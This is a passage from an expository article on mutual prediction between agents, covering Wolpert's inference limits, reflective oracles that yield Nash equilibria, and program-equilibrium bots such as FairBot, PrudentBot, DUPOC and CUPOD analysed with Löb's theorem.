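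Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can weakly infer each other. Devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. If Ann's device and Bob's could infer each other, Ann could set hers up to answer whether Bob's will conclude yes, which would make the two conclusions match. Bob could set his up to answer whether Ann's will conclude no, which would make them differ. These are the opposing aims of the two players in matching pennies. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together, and the conclusions would then have to be both the same and different.

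The proof doesn't depend on speed, memory or the laws of physics, so it applies equally to machines with oracles and to devices that deliver their answers after the event. It does, however, require the devices to be distinguishable. If a single switch sets both devices, so that both always answer the "yes" question or both the "no" question, the contradiction disappears. Their conclusions agree when the switch is on "yes" and differ when it is on "no", so each device infers the other. Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which a device can answer while forcing the other into any chosen setup. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not distinguishable.

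Wolpert also shows that although every device fails to infer something, there is no quantity that all devices fail to infer. The French mathematician Laplace had imagined an intellect, later called his demon, that could calculate the whole future from complete knowledge of the present. Wolpert's restatement, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), considers adding a second demon to infer whatever the first misses, and concludes that two distinguishable demons still cannot infer each other. These limits apply to predictors inside the universe. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish this embedded prediction from prediction by an observer outside the universe, whose forecasts cannot affect anything in it.

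### What remains predictable

A program can still predict particular opponents exactly, despite these proofs. For example, it can predict any program that halts within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Two programs can also predict each other. If both always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, each could contain a correct statement of what the other will do. Rubinstein shows that a machine can recognise its own code, so two copies of a machine that cooperates only with itself can each correctly predict that the other will cooperate. The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every opponent, and mutual prediction when one player can use the prediction to make it false.

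Predicting probabilities instead of actions helps in some cases. Scriven denied this, because a chooser can falsify a statistical forecast too. If the forecast is that she will take one of the first half of her options *r*% of the time, she can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. This method fails when *r* is 50, because she then makes the forecast true. She could still defeat every forecast by playing heads if the forecast chance of heads is 50% or less and tails otherwise, a reaction as sharp as that of the voters whose support jumps at 50%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, so approximate forecasts fail too. Probabilities therefore help only if players cannot react so sharply. Fallenstein and colleagues ensure this with an oracle that may answer at random on the threshold. Wolpert also proves impossibility results for probabilistic devices, so some limits remain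 even then.

A predictor of definite actions could instead run each program for a fixed number of steps and output "don't know" if the program has not finished. It would never be wrong, and a higher limit would produce fewer "don't know" answers, although someone could always write a version of Contrary that outlasts the new limit. The diagonal argument does not show how often a player would meet such an opponent. Rubinstein doubted that the lack of a perfectly rational machine was a good reason to study bounded rationality. He thought ordinary limits on time, machine size and observation caused the more interesting difficulties.

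## Reflective oracles and exact prediction of probabilities

Scriven's defiant chooser can defeat every forecast of her probabilities only if she can find out for certain whether the forecast chance of heads is above 50%. A reflective oracle answers such questions correctly except when the probability equals the threshold, and this exception is enough to prevent her from defeating every forecast. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle is mathematically possible, and that agents who consult it about each other play a Nash equilibrium.

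### The oracle's two rules

The machines in this construction are Turing machines with two extra abilities. They can toss a coin with any rational probability of heads, and they can put a query to the oracle. A query names a machine *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1, and asks whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*. *M* may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and must obey two rules:

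- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers 1.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers 0.

If the probability equals *p*, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds. An oracle that obeys the rules for a set of queries is "reflective on" that set, and one that obeys them for all queries is simply reflective. Its answers are independent of each other, even when a machine repeats the same query. (These rules assume that *M* always halts and returns 0 or 1. A more general version also covers machines that may run forever.)

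In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a reflective oracle as a way to replace the usual hierarchy of ever-stronger oracles with a single oracle. This oracle answers questions about machines that use it, which seems to risk paradox.

Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether it will itself return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* is less than 1/2, then 1 − *x* is more than 1/2, so the oracle must always answer 1, which contradicts *x* being less than 1/2. If *x* is more than 1/2, the oracle must always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. If *x* is exactly 1/2, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random. *A Formal Solution to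 the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss.

Other attempts to contradict the oracle fail in the same way. If the machine queries a threshold of 0.4 instead, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.6, and the machine returns 1 with probability 0.4. A machine could also query 1/2 twice, in case the two answers differ. Suppose it returns 0 if both answers are 1, and returns 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *x*². The oracle must therefore answer 1 with probability about 0.71, so that the machine returns 1 exactly half the time.

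An agent can use the oracle to find another agent's probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) relies on this method. The agent first asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of length 1/1,024. If a threshold equals the probability, a random answer does no harm, because the probability is an endpoint of both halves. Agents can therefore predict each other's probabilities as precisely as they like. However, they cannot establish that a probability is exactly 1/2, so they cannot react to it as abruptly as the defiant chooser would have to.

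### An agent that makes one query

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory of games that treats players as ordinary objects in the world, because the physical world, unlike a textbook game, doesn't come with a list of players. They describe the whole world with a program that computes what happens and may contain any number of agents.

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1. To evaluate an action, it considers what the world program would produce if that action replaced the agent's own output and everything else stayed the same. This is a version of causal decision theory, which judges an action by the consequences it causes. The agent works as follows:

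1. It measures payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It has the code of a machine *E*, which runs the world once with action 1 and once with action 0. If the payoffs are *u*₁ and *u*₀, *E* returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2.
3. It asks the oracle whether *E* returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the answer as its action.

The formula turns a difference in payoffs, which lies between −1 and 1, into a probability. Equal payoffs give 1/2. If the payoffs depend on chance, or the agent is unsure what world it is in, *E* returns 1 with a probability that reflects the expected difference. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the oracle must answer 1 in that case. If action 0 has the higher expected payoff, the oracle must answer 0. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer is a best choice.

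For example, suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. Dividing by 20 gives payoffs of 1 and 0.75, so *E* returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes action 0 and earns $20.

The agent queries the oracle once and halts, without running *E*. Running *E* would also run the other agents, but each of them halts after one query too. If two agents in the same world instead estimated their payoffs by running the world many times, neither would ever finish. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

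### From single agents to Nash equilibrium

Suppose two of these agents play matching pennies, where action 1 is heads. The matcher plays heads with probability *a* and the mismatcher with probability *b*.

The matcher's expected payoff is *b* from heads and 1 − *b* from tails, so its machine *E* returns 1 with probability (*b* − (1 − *b*) + 1)/2 = *b*. The mismatcher's expected payoff is 1 − *a* from heads and *a* from tails, so its machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *a*. In effect, the matcher asks whether the mismatcher is more likely to play heads than tails, and the mismatcher asks whether the matcher is more likely to play tails than heads.

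If *b* were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 to the matcher, so *a* would be 1. The mismatcher's machine would then never return 1, so the oracle would always answer 0 to the mismatcher and *b* would be 0. If *b* were below 1/2, the same steps would make *a* 0 and *b* 1. So *b* must be 1/2. *a* must also be 1/2, because any other value would make the mismatcher play one side for certain. The randomness in the agents' play comes entirely from the oracle's answers, since neither agent tosses a coin of its own.

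Fallenstein and colleagues prove this in general. If every player in a game is an agent of this kind, their probabilities of taking each action form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the queries they make. This is because the two rules, applied to an agent's query, require that the agent never take an action with a lower expected payoff than the alternative, so its strategy is a best response.

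Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. An oracle that answers the agents' own queries according to the equilibrium probabilities is reflective on those queries. By the existence theorem for reflective oracles, it can be extended to a reflective oracle on all queries without changing those answers.

In the stag hunt, dividing the payoffs by 4 makes the stag worth 1 and the hare 3/4. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *q*, a hunter's machine *E* returns 1 (for stag) with probability *q*/2 + 1/8, which exceeds 1/2 only if *q* exceeds 3/4. Three kinds of oracle are consistent with these numbers. One always answers "stag" to both hunters, one always answers "hare", and one answers "stag" to each with probability 3/4. Under the third, the two hunters choose different animals with probability 3/8 even if they run identical code,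 because their queries receive independent answers.

For agents of this kind, the construction also fully answers the objection that players in a mixed equilibrium have no reason to randomise in the required proportions. They don't need one, because when both actions are equally good, an agent follows the oracle's answer, and any odds other than the required ones would break the oracle's rules somewhere. But this solution builds the proportions into the oracle, so Rasmusen's government would still have no motive of its own to give aid half the time.

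Leike and colleagues extend the result to games that go on indefinitely, where each player's best strategy depends on the others' best strategies for all future rounds. If the players know the game and each other's strategies, there are strategies that are all optimal against each other and that machines with a reflective oracle can carry out. These strategies are optimal even after sequences of moves that never occur in play, a property called subgame perfection.

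### Why a reflective oracle exists

Nash's theorem is enough to prove that a reflective oracle exists for a finite list of queries. Suppose the machines on the list make only queries that are also on the list, and each machine makes at most *B* of them. Fallenstein and colleagues turn a list of *n* queries into a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Each query (*M*, *p*) has a main player. If she chooses 0, her payoff is *p*, and if she chooses 1, it is the probability that *M* returns 1. In equilibrium, she chooses 1 for certain if that probability is above *p* and 0 for certain if it is below, as the oracle must.

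The game includes other players because a machine may repeat a query and needs independent answers. Each main player has *B* copies that supply these answers. Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies against its own opponent, with payoffs that force the copy to use the same probabilities as the main player. The machine that asked about itself twice would need a game with five players. Any method of finding Nash equilibria therefore also finds the oracle's answers to a list of this kind.

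The full proof has to cover infinitely many queries at once. It uses a function called "query", which gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and a function called "eval", which gives the probability that each machine returns 1. The two functions can start with any values between 0 and 1, even if they are inconsistent with each other. The proof then defines a rule for correcting them.

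The new value of query(*M*, *p*) is 1 if eval(*M*) is greater than *p*, 0 if it is less, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal. The new value of eval(*M*) depends on the machine's next step, and the proof treats the state of the machine after that step as a new machine:

- If *M* halts and returns 1 or 0, eval(*M*) is 1 or 0.
- If *M* performs an ordinary step of computation and becomes *N*, eval(*M*) is the old eval(*N*).
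- If *M* tosses a coin, eval(*M*) is the average of the old values for the two machines it could become, weighted by the probabilities of the toss.
- If *M* consults the oracle, eval(*M*) is a similar average, weighted by the old value of query.

A fixed point is a pair of functions that this rule can return unchanged. At a fixed point, the oracle's answers are correct for the machine behaviour that those answers produce. For the machine *M* that contradicts the oracle, eval(*M*) equals 1 − query(*M*, 1/2), and eval(*M*) and query(*M*, 1/2) are both 1/2 at the only fixed point.

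The rest of the proof resembles Nash's. The set of possible pairs is compact and convex, the rule always returns a non-empty convex set, and its graph is closed. Convexity depends on letting the oracle randomise at a tie, just as it depended on mixed strategies in matching pennies. Kakutani's theorem applies only to finitely many dimensions. This problem has infinitely many, one for every machine and every query, so the proof uses Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem to infinite dimensions.

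The same argument applies to machines that may never halt. At the fixed point, eval(*M*) lies between the probability that *M* returns 1 and the probability that it doesn't return 0. If *M* returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, eval(*M*) can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. If *M* never halts, eval(*M*) can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Approximating the oracle

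No program can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to a precision chosen in advance. If one could, a second program could use it to calculate, without consulting the oracle, how likely the oracle was to answer 1 to a query about the second program, and then do the opposite of the likelier answer. The second program would behave like Contrary, the program that defeats Predict. It would involve no randomness, so a random answer from the oracle could not resolve the contradiction.

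Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is nevertheless *limit-computable*. This means that, for each query, a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the oracle's probability of answering 1. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, which will be close to that probability if the program has run for long enough, but one doesn't know how long is enough. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision", and extend the proof from machines with two possible outputs to machines with any finite number of outputs.

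The program numbers all possible queries, then searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at level *k* gives a probability for each of the first *k* queries, in multiples of 1/2^*k*. The program tests it by running the machines in those queries for *k* steps, ignoring any run that takes longer or makes a query further down the list. The partial oracle passes if the outputs found so far don't break the oracle's rules. The program then looks for one at the next level that also passes and gives nearly the same answers to the earlier queries. If it finds none, it goes back and tries another partial oracle.

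A reflective oracle exists, and rounding off its answers gives a partial oracle that passes at every level, so the search can always continue. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the program can revise its choice at that level only finitely often and eventually settles on an answer. But a partial oracle may pass a million tests and fail the next, so nobody watching the program can be sure it has settled.

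So no single method can use every reflective oracle to decide whether programs halt. Such a method would work with the limit-computable oracle, and a machine that could decide halting could also calculate that oracle's answers and contradict them. Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle is free to encode any probability distribution in its answers about machines that never halt, including distributions that no program can approximate.

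Limit-computability brings the oracle closer to something a real machine could use, and Leike and colleagues needed it for their work on agents that learn to predict each other. It is less useful to players who must act by a deadline, because two players who stop the search at different times may be using different partial oracles and then cannot rely on predicting each other correctly.

### Sharing an oracle

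The theorems assume that all the agents consult the same oracle. Suppose that Ann and Bob play a stag hunt with different oracles. Hers always answers "stag", and his always answers "hare". Both oracles are reflective, but Ann's answers questions about a Bob who uses her oracle, and the real Bob uses a different one. As a result, she hunts the stag alone and gets nothing.

The assumption that players share an oracle makes no difference in matching pennies, because every reflective oracle gives both players probabilities of 1/2. It matters in games with several equilibria, where sharing an oracle amounts to agreeing on which one to play. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players. They suggest, more speculatively, that it could be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

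According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), one reflective oracle can support agents with different prior beliefs. The agents can also have different sets of actions. To allow this, Wyeth and colleagues used a single oracle that distinguishes between types of output. They had considered giving each agent a separate oracle, but those oracles would have had to answer questions about each other consistently.

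The theorems also don't determine which equilibrium the shared oracle selects, so it may be one that is worse for everybody. Proposals for "cooperative oracles" try to address this by choosing among oracles. Without such an addition, reflective oracles explain how agents can predict each other correctly, but not why they make one set of correct predictions rather than another.

### Defection against a copy

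When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma, both always defect, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. With payoffs divided by 3 and cooperation as action 1, *E* returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2, or 1/3, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent defects.

The calculation is the same if the opponent is an exact copy. When *E* tests cooperation, it replaces only the agent's own output and leaves the copy's unchanged. The agent therefore compares cooperating and defecting against the same behaviour by the copy, even though the copy runs the same code and makes the same kind of query.

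People disagree about whether this is a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent with a copy should act as if its decision steered both of them, and say the answer depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". Fallenstein and colleagues draw it around a single output. Their link with Nash equilibrium requires this, because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of this game. An agent with the same oracle could reach a different answer if it treated its own choice as evidence about its copy's, so defection follows from how these agents use the oracle's predictions.

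### Unlimited computing power

Demski and Garrabrant welcome reflective oracles as a way to reason about agents as we would about any other part of the world, but they see the agents' need for unlimited processing power as a major limitation. Such agents are *logically omniscient*, meaning they know every consequence of their beliefs. A real reasoner might know an opponent's complete code and still be unsure what it will do, because working that out takes too long. A reflective oracle removes this uncertainty instantly, so the theory can't describe a player who is still working out what an opponent will do.

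One could defend the theory as an idealisation that helps us understand mutual prediction even if nobody can build a reflective oracle. Demski and Garrabrant accept this defence of idealised models in general, but warn that the feature that makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike what it is meant to explain. The defence seems adequate for the question of whether consistent predictions exist, since reflective oracles clearly show that they do, but it is weaker for how agents reach those predictions, because the oracle gives in one step the answers that agents would otherwise have to work out.

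## Proof instead of simulation in program games

Nobody can build a reflective oracle, but ordinary programs can also avoid running each other by reasoning about each other's code. For example, if a program counts to a trillion and then defects against any opponent, a few lines of its code are enough to prove that it will defect, without waiting for it to finish counting. An agent can search for a proof of what its opponent will do without running the opponent. This works even against some opponents that are searching for a proof about the agent.

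### Choosing programs instead of actions

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of a program game. Each player in an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, submits a program that reads the other players' programs and chooses an action for that player. Every permitted program must halt and output an action when it plays any other permitted program. For each action, the permitted programs include one that ignores its input and always plays that action.

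Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) defined a *program equilibrium* as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Such an equilibrium can produce actions that are not an equilibrium of the original game, because a player who changes her program also changes the input to her opponent's program, which may change the opponent's action.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described one before Tennenholtz, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. When two copies meet in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. No regress arises, because CliqueBot only compares two texts. (Binmore still thought cooperation in this game irrational.)

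Comparing texts makes the cooperation fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that if one player adds a comment to the code, the two programs defect against each other, even though comments don't affect what a program does. They would also defect if a single character differed or if they were written in different programming languages. A player could give her program a list of acceptable codes, but she would have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation, and her program would not reason about its opponent.

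### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. In this idealised version the proof can be any length, so FairBot is a mathematical definition that a computer couldn't run.

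FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove from its code. FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because Peano arithmetic proves only true statements (as nearly all mathematicians believe) and so cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

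When FairBot meets FairBot, both cooperate, but this outcome is harder to guess. A proof that one cooperates would seem to have to show that the other finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on without end. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

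The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P*". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*. In words, if the axioms prove that *P* is true if provable, they prove *P* itself. This is odd because "if it is provable, it is true" sounds harmless for any statement. Critch's example is the unsolved Riemann hypothesis. If Peano arithmetic could prove that the hypothesis is true if provable, it could prove the hypothesis, and would therefore prove a falsehood if the hypothesis were false. So Peano arithmetic can prove □*P* → *P* only for statements *P* that it already proves.

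For two FairBots, however, "if it is provable, it is true" follows directly from the code. Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □*B* → *A*, because the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *B*.
2. □*A* → *B*, because the second cooperates if there is a proof of *A*.
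3. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
5. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 3 and 4.
6. *A* and *B*, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Line 5 is only the conditional statement that the FairBots cooperate if there is a proof that they do. Löb's theorem turns it into a proof that they cooperate, which is the proof both FairBots need.

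To see what became of the regress, one has to look inside Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate, for which line 5 gives □*P* → *P*. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then *P*". Logicians can write such a sentence by the same trick that lets a program rebuild its own code.
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. It yields a proof of "if Ψ is provable, then *P*". One can also write out a check of the proof of Ψ, which is itself a proof that Ψ is provable. Together these make a proof of *P*. So □Ψ → □*P*.
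3. Since □*P* → *P*, it follows that □Ψ → *P*.
4. Step 3 is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 1 to 3 have proved Ψ.
5. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 3, *P* is true.

The sentence Ψ refers to itself, so a finite argument about it avoids the infinite regress of spelling out every level of "he proves that she proves". The argument also doesn't require either FairBot to move first.

The two FairBots need not share any code and can be written in different programming languages, because the six lines use only the rule that each bot follows.

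Critch and colleagues suggest an analogy for human institutions. Suppose two companies inspect each other's bylaws and staff, and find that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. They could then sign a statement, with no penalties attached, predicting that both will cooperate. The prediction is circular, but it makes itself true because each company learns from it that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates too. The analogy is not a theorem, and the inspections would have to be good enough for each company to be sure of the other's policy.

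### Why the outcome is unique

The equations for two FairBots, *A* = □*B* and *B* = □*A*, have only one solution, mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is not a solution, even though neither FairBot would then be cooperating with a defector. If two programs instead simulate and copy each other, their equations are *A* = *B* and *B* = *A*, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are solutions.

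This follows from the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies □. Take an equation *p* ↔ φ(*p*), where *p* occurs in the formula φ(*p*) only inside a □. By the theorem, some formula without *p* solves the equation, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. If *p* occurs outside a □, the equation may have two solutions, as *p* ↔ *p* does, or none, as *p* ↔ not *p* does. Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with *modal agents*, programs that act only on what is provable about their opponents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it responds to a program's text and not just to its behaviour.

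One can compute the solution level by level, using a method named after Saul Kripke. The levels are numbered from 0, and □*P* counts as true at a level if *P* is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □*P* counts as true there, as it would be if arithmetic contained a contradiction and therefore proved everything. Each level depends only on those below it, so the calculation never loops and has only one possible result. After finitely many levels the answers stop changing, and these final answers are the agents' actual actions.

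Everything counts as provable at level 0, so when FairBot plays FairBot, □*A* and □*B* are both true there and both agents cooperate. At each higher level, both have cooperated at every lower level, so they cooperate again. Against DefectBot, FairBot also cooperates at level 0, but it defects at every higher level because DefectBot defected at level 0.

The theorem guarantees exactly one outcome even in matching pennies, but it allows the agents to fail to predict each other, so the sceptics' diagonal argument still stands. Suppose the matcher plays heads if there is a proof that the mismatcher plays heads, and otherwise tails. The mismatcher plays heads if there is a proof that the matcher plays tails, and otherwise tails. Working up the levels, both settle on tails from level 2, and the matcher wins. If the mismatcher instead plays tails when there is a proof that the matcher plays heads,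 and otherwise heads, the matcher settles on tails, the mismatcher settles on heads, and the mismatcher wins. Neither player finds a proof in either version, so both play their defaults, and these arbitrary choices decide the winner, as with Rubinstein's machines that never halt.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues reject the idea that this is decent of FairBot, and use the common cold as an example. If you go out with a cold, you may infect your friends, but the virus could also mutate and put you in hospital. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, and nobody thinks they owe it cooperation in return.

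Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if two proofs exist. The first, in Peano arithmetic, must show that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second must show that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which CooperateBot doesn't do. The second proof may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption because an opponent like FairBot defects against DefectBot only if its search for a proof fails, and every search would succeed if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent. The consistency has to be assumed because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

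In the calculation by levels, assuming consistency means ignoring level 0 when checking the second condition. The table shows what the first-named program does at each level.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
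| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot without the extra assumption, against itself | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot for a payoff of 3, and is as hard to exploit as FairBot. Without the extra assumption, it could not cooperate with itself.

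Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent needs a test against a third program to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent looks only at how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return. The agent has the same information about FairBot and CooperateBot, that each provably cooperates with it, so it must cooperate with both.

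No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against that program alone. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach cooperation with the sufficiently cautious ones. They looked for a weaker sense in which PrudentBot might be optimal but did not find a satisfactory one.

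### Searching with a limited budget

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch and colleagues study two programs that search for proofs of at most *k* characters:

- DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is FairBot with a limit.
- CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect against it, and otherwise cooperates.

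The limit on proof length matters even against simple opponents. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot because 10 characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

For two DUPOCs, the ordinary form of Löb's theorem is no use, because it says nothing about the length of the proof. Critch proved a version that does. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and write □ₙ*P* for "there is a proof of *P* with at most *n* characters". Suppose the proof system proves, for every *k*, that

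□_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*),

where the limit *f*(*k*) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of *k*. Then there is a threshold above which the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k*. In a proof system where checking a proof takes a number of characters proportional to its length, any *f*(*k*) that grows faster than the logarithm is enough.

The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write *k*. A proof about a search with a limit of *k* characters has to include *k*, but it doesn't have to list everything searched. Writing a limit of a trillion takes 13 digits. The self-referring proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it. For two DUPOCs, *p*(*k*) is the statement that they cooperate, and *f*(*k*) is *k*. If there is a proof of *p*(*k*) within the limit, they find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. They therefore cooperate when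 *k* is large enough.

Critch also shows that two programs can cooperate even if they are quite different. He calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit is higher for opponents with longer code. Any two fair agents cooperate once both their limits are above some threshold, even if the limits differ.

The same theorem implies that two CUPODs defect against each other when *k* is large. Each defects if there is a short enough proof that they defect, and the theorem guarantees such a proof for large *k*. Two CUPODs with large limits therefore get 1 each, while two DUPOCs get 2 each, even though CUPOD looks like the nicer program because it cooperates when it finds no proof of defection and never defects against a cooperator. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't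 understand each other may stop cooperating when they become more open.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit. DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. There are four possibilities:

- Both searches succeed, so DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects.
- Only DUPOC's search succeeds, so both cooperate.
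- Only CUPOD's search succeeds, so both defect.
- Neither search succeeds, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

They conjectured that the last is right. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that their searches should succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates when it in fact defects, which is impossible in a sound proof system, so both should fail. But swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. The symmetry is therefore imperfect, and one program might find a proof when the other doesn't.

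Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by specifying a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without stating which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. They also designed the names of programs inside a proof so that the swap turns a statement about DUPOC into the matching statement about CUPOD. The two searches must then both succeed or both fail, and soundness rules out both succeeding. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates at every limit, and in the report's prisoner's dilemma DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

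This settles the question for their proof system, but the argument would give no answer in one where the symbols for the two actions had different lengths. Neither program predicts the other here. CUPOD does cooperate, but DUPOC can't find a proof of this within its limit, and exploits CUPOD only because it defects by default when it finds no proof.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean 4, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, which doesn't affect the proof's validity because the kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it. The kernel can't check whether the definitions express what Duclaux and colleagues meant, so a reader still has to examine ten of them. Critch had assumed that the length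 of a check grows in proportion to the length of the proof. For their own system, Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for the version of Löb's theorem they need.

The work also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They had stated that this program cooperates with CooperateBot. But a proof that the program defects also proves that implication, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The program therefore defects if there is a short enough proof that it defects. By Löb's theorem, it defects against everyone if the limit on proof length is large enough.

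Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with itself. The other nine depend on an open question about proof length. For example, one of the twelve cooperates with every program except CUPOD, which it recognises by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CUPOD's. This search fails against DUPOC, so the program cooperates. To predict this, DUPOC has to prove, within *k* characters, that a search through proofs of up to *k* characters fails.

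Such a proof can't always fit within the search limit. One counterexample is a version of the program Contrary with a limit on its predictor. It searches for a proof that it will defect against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. So it finds none and defects. A proof that its search fails would also prove that it defects, so that proof must be longer than the search allows.

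In the nine open pairings, a short proof that the search fails would also give a short proof that the system contains no contradiction within about *k* characters. Logicians know that such a consistency proof can't be shorter than some small power of *k*, but not whether it can be about as short as *k*. If it can't, DUPOC defects against the program that singles out CUPOD. If DUPOC finds a short enough proof, both programs cooperate.

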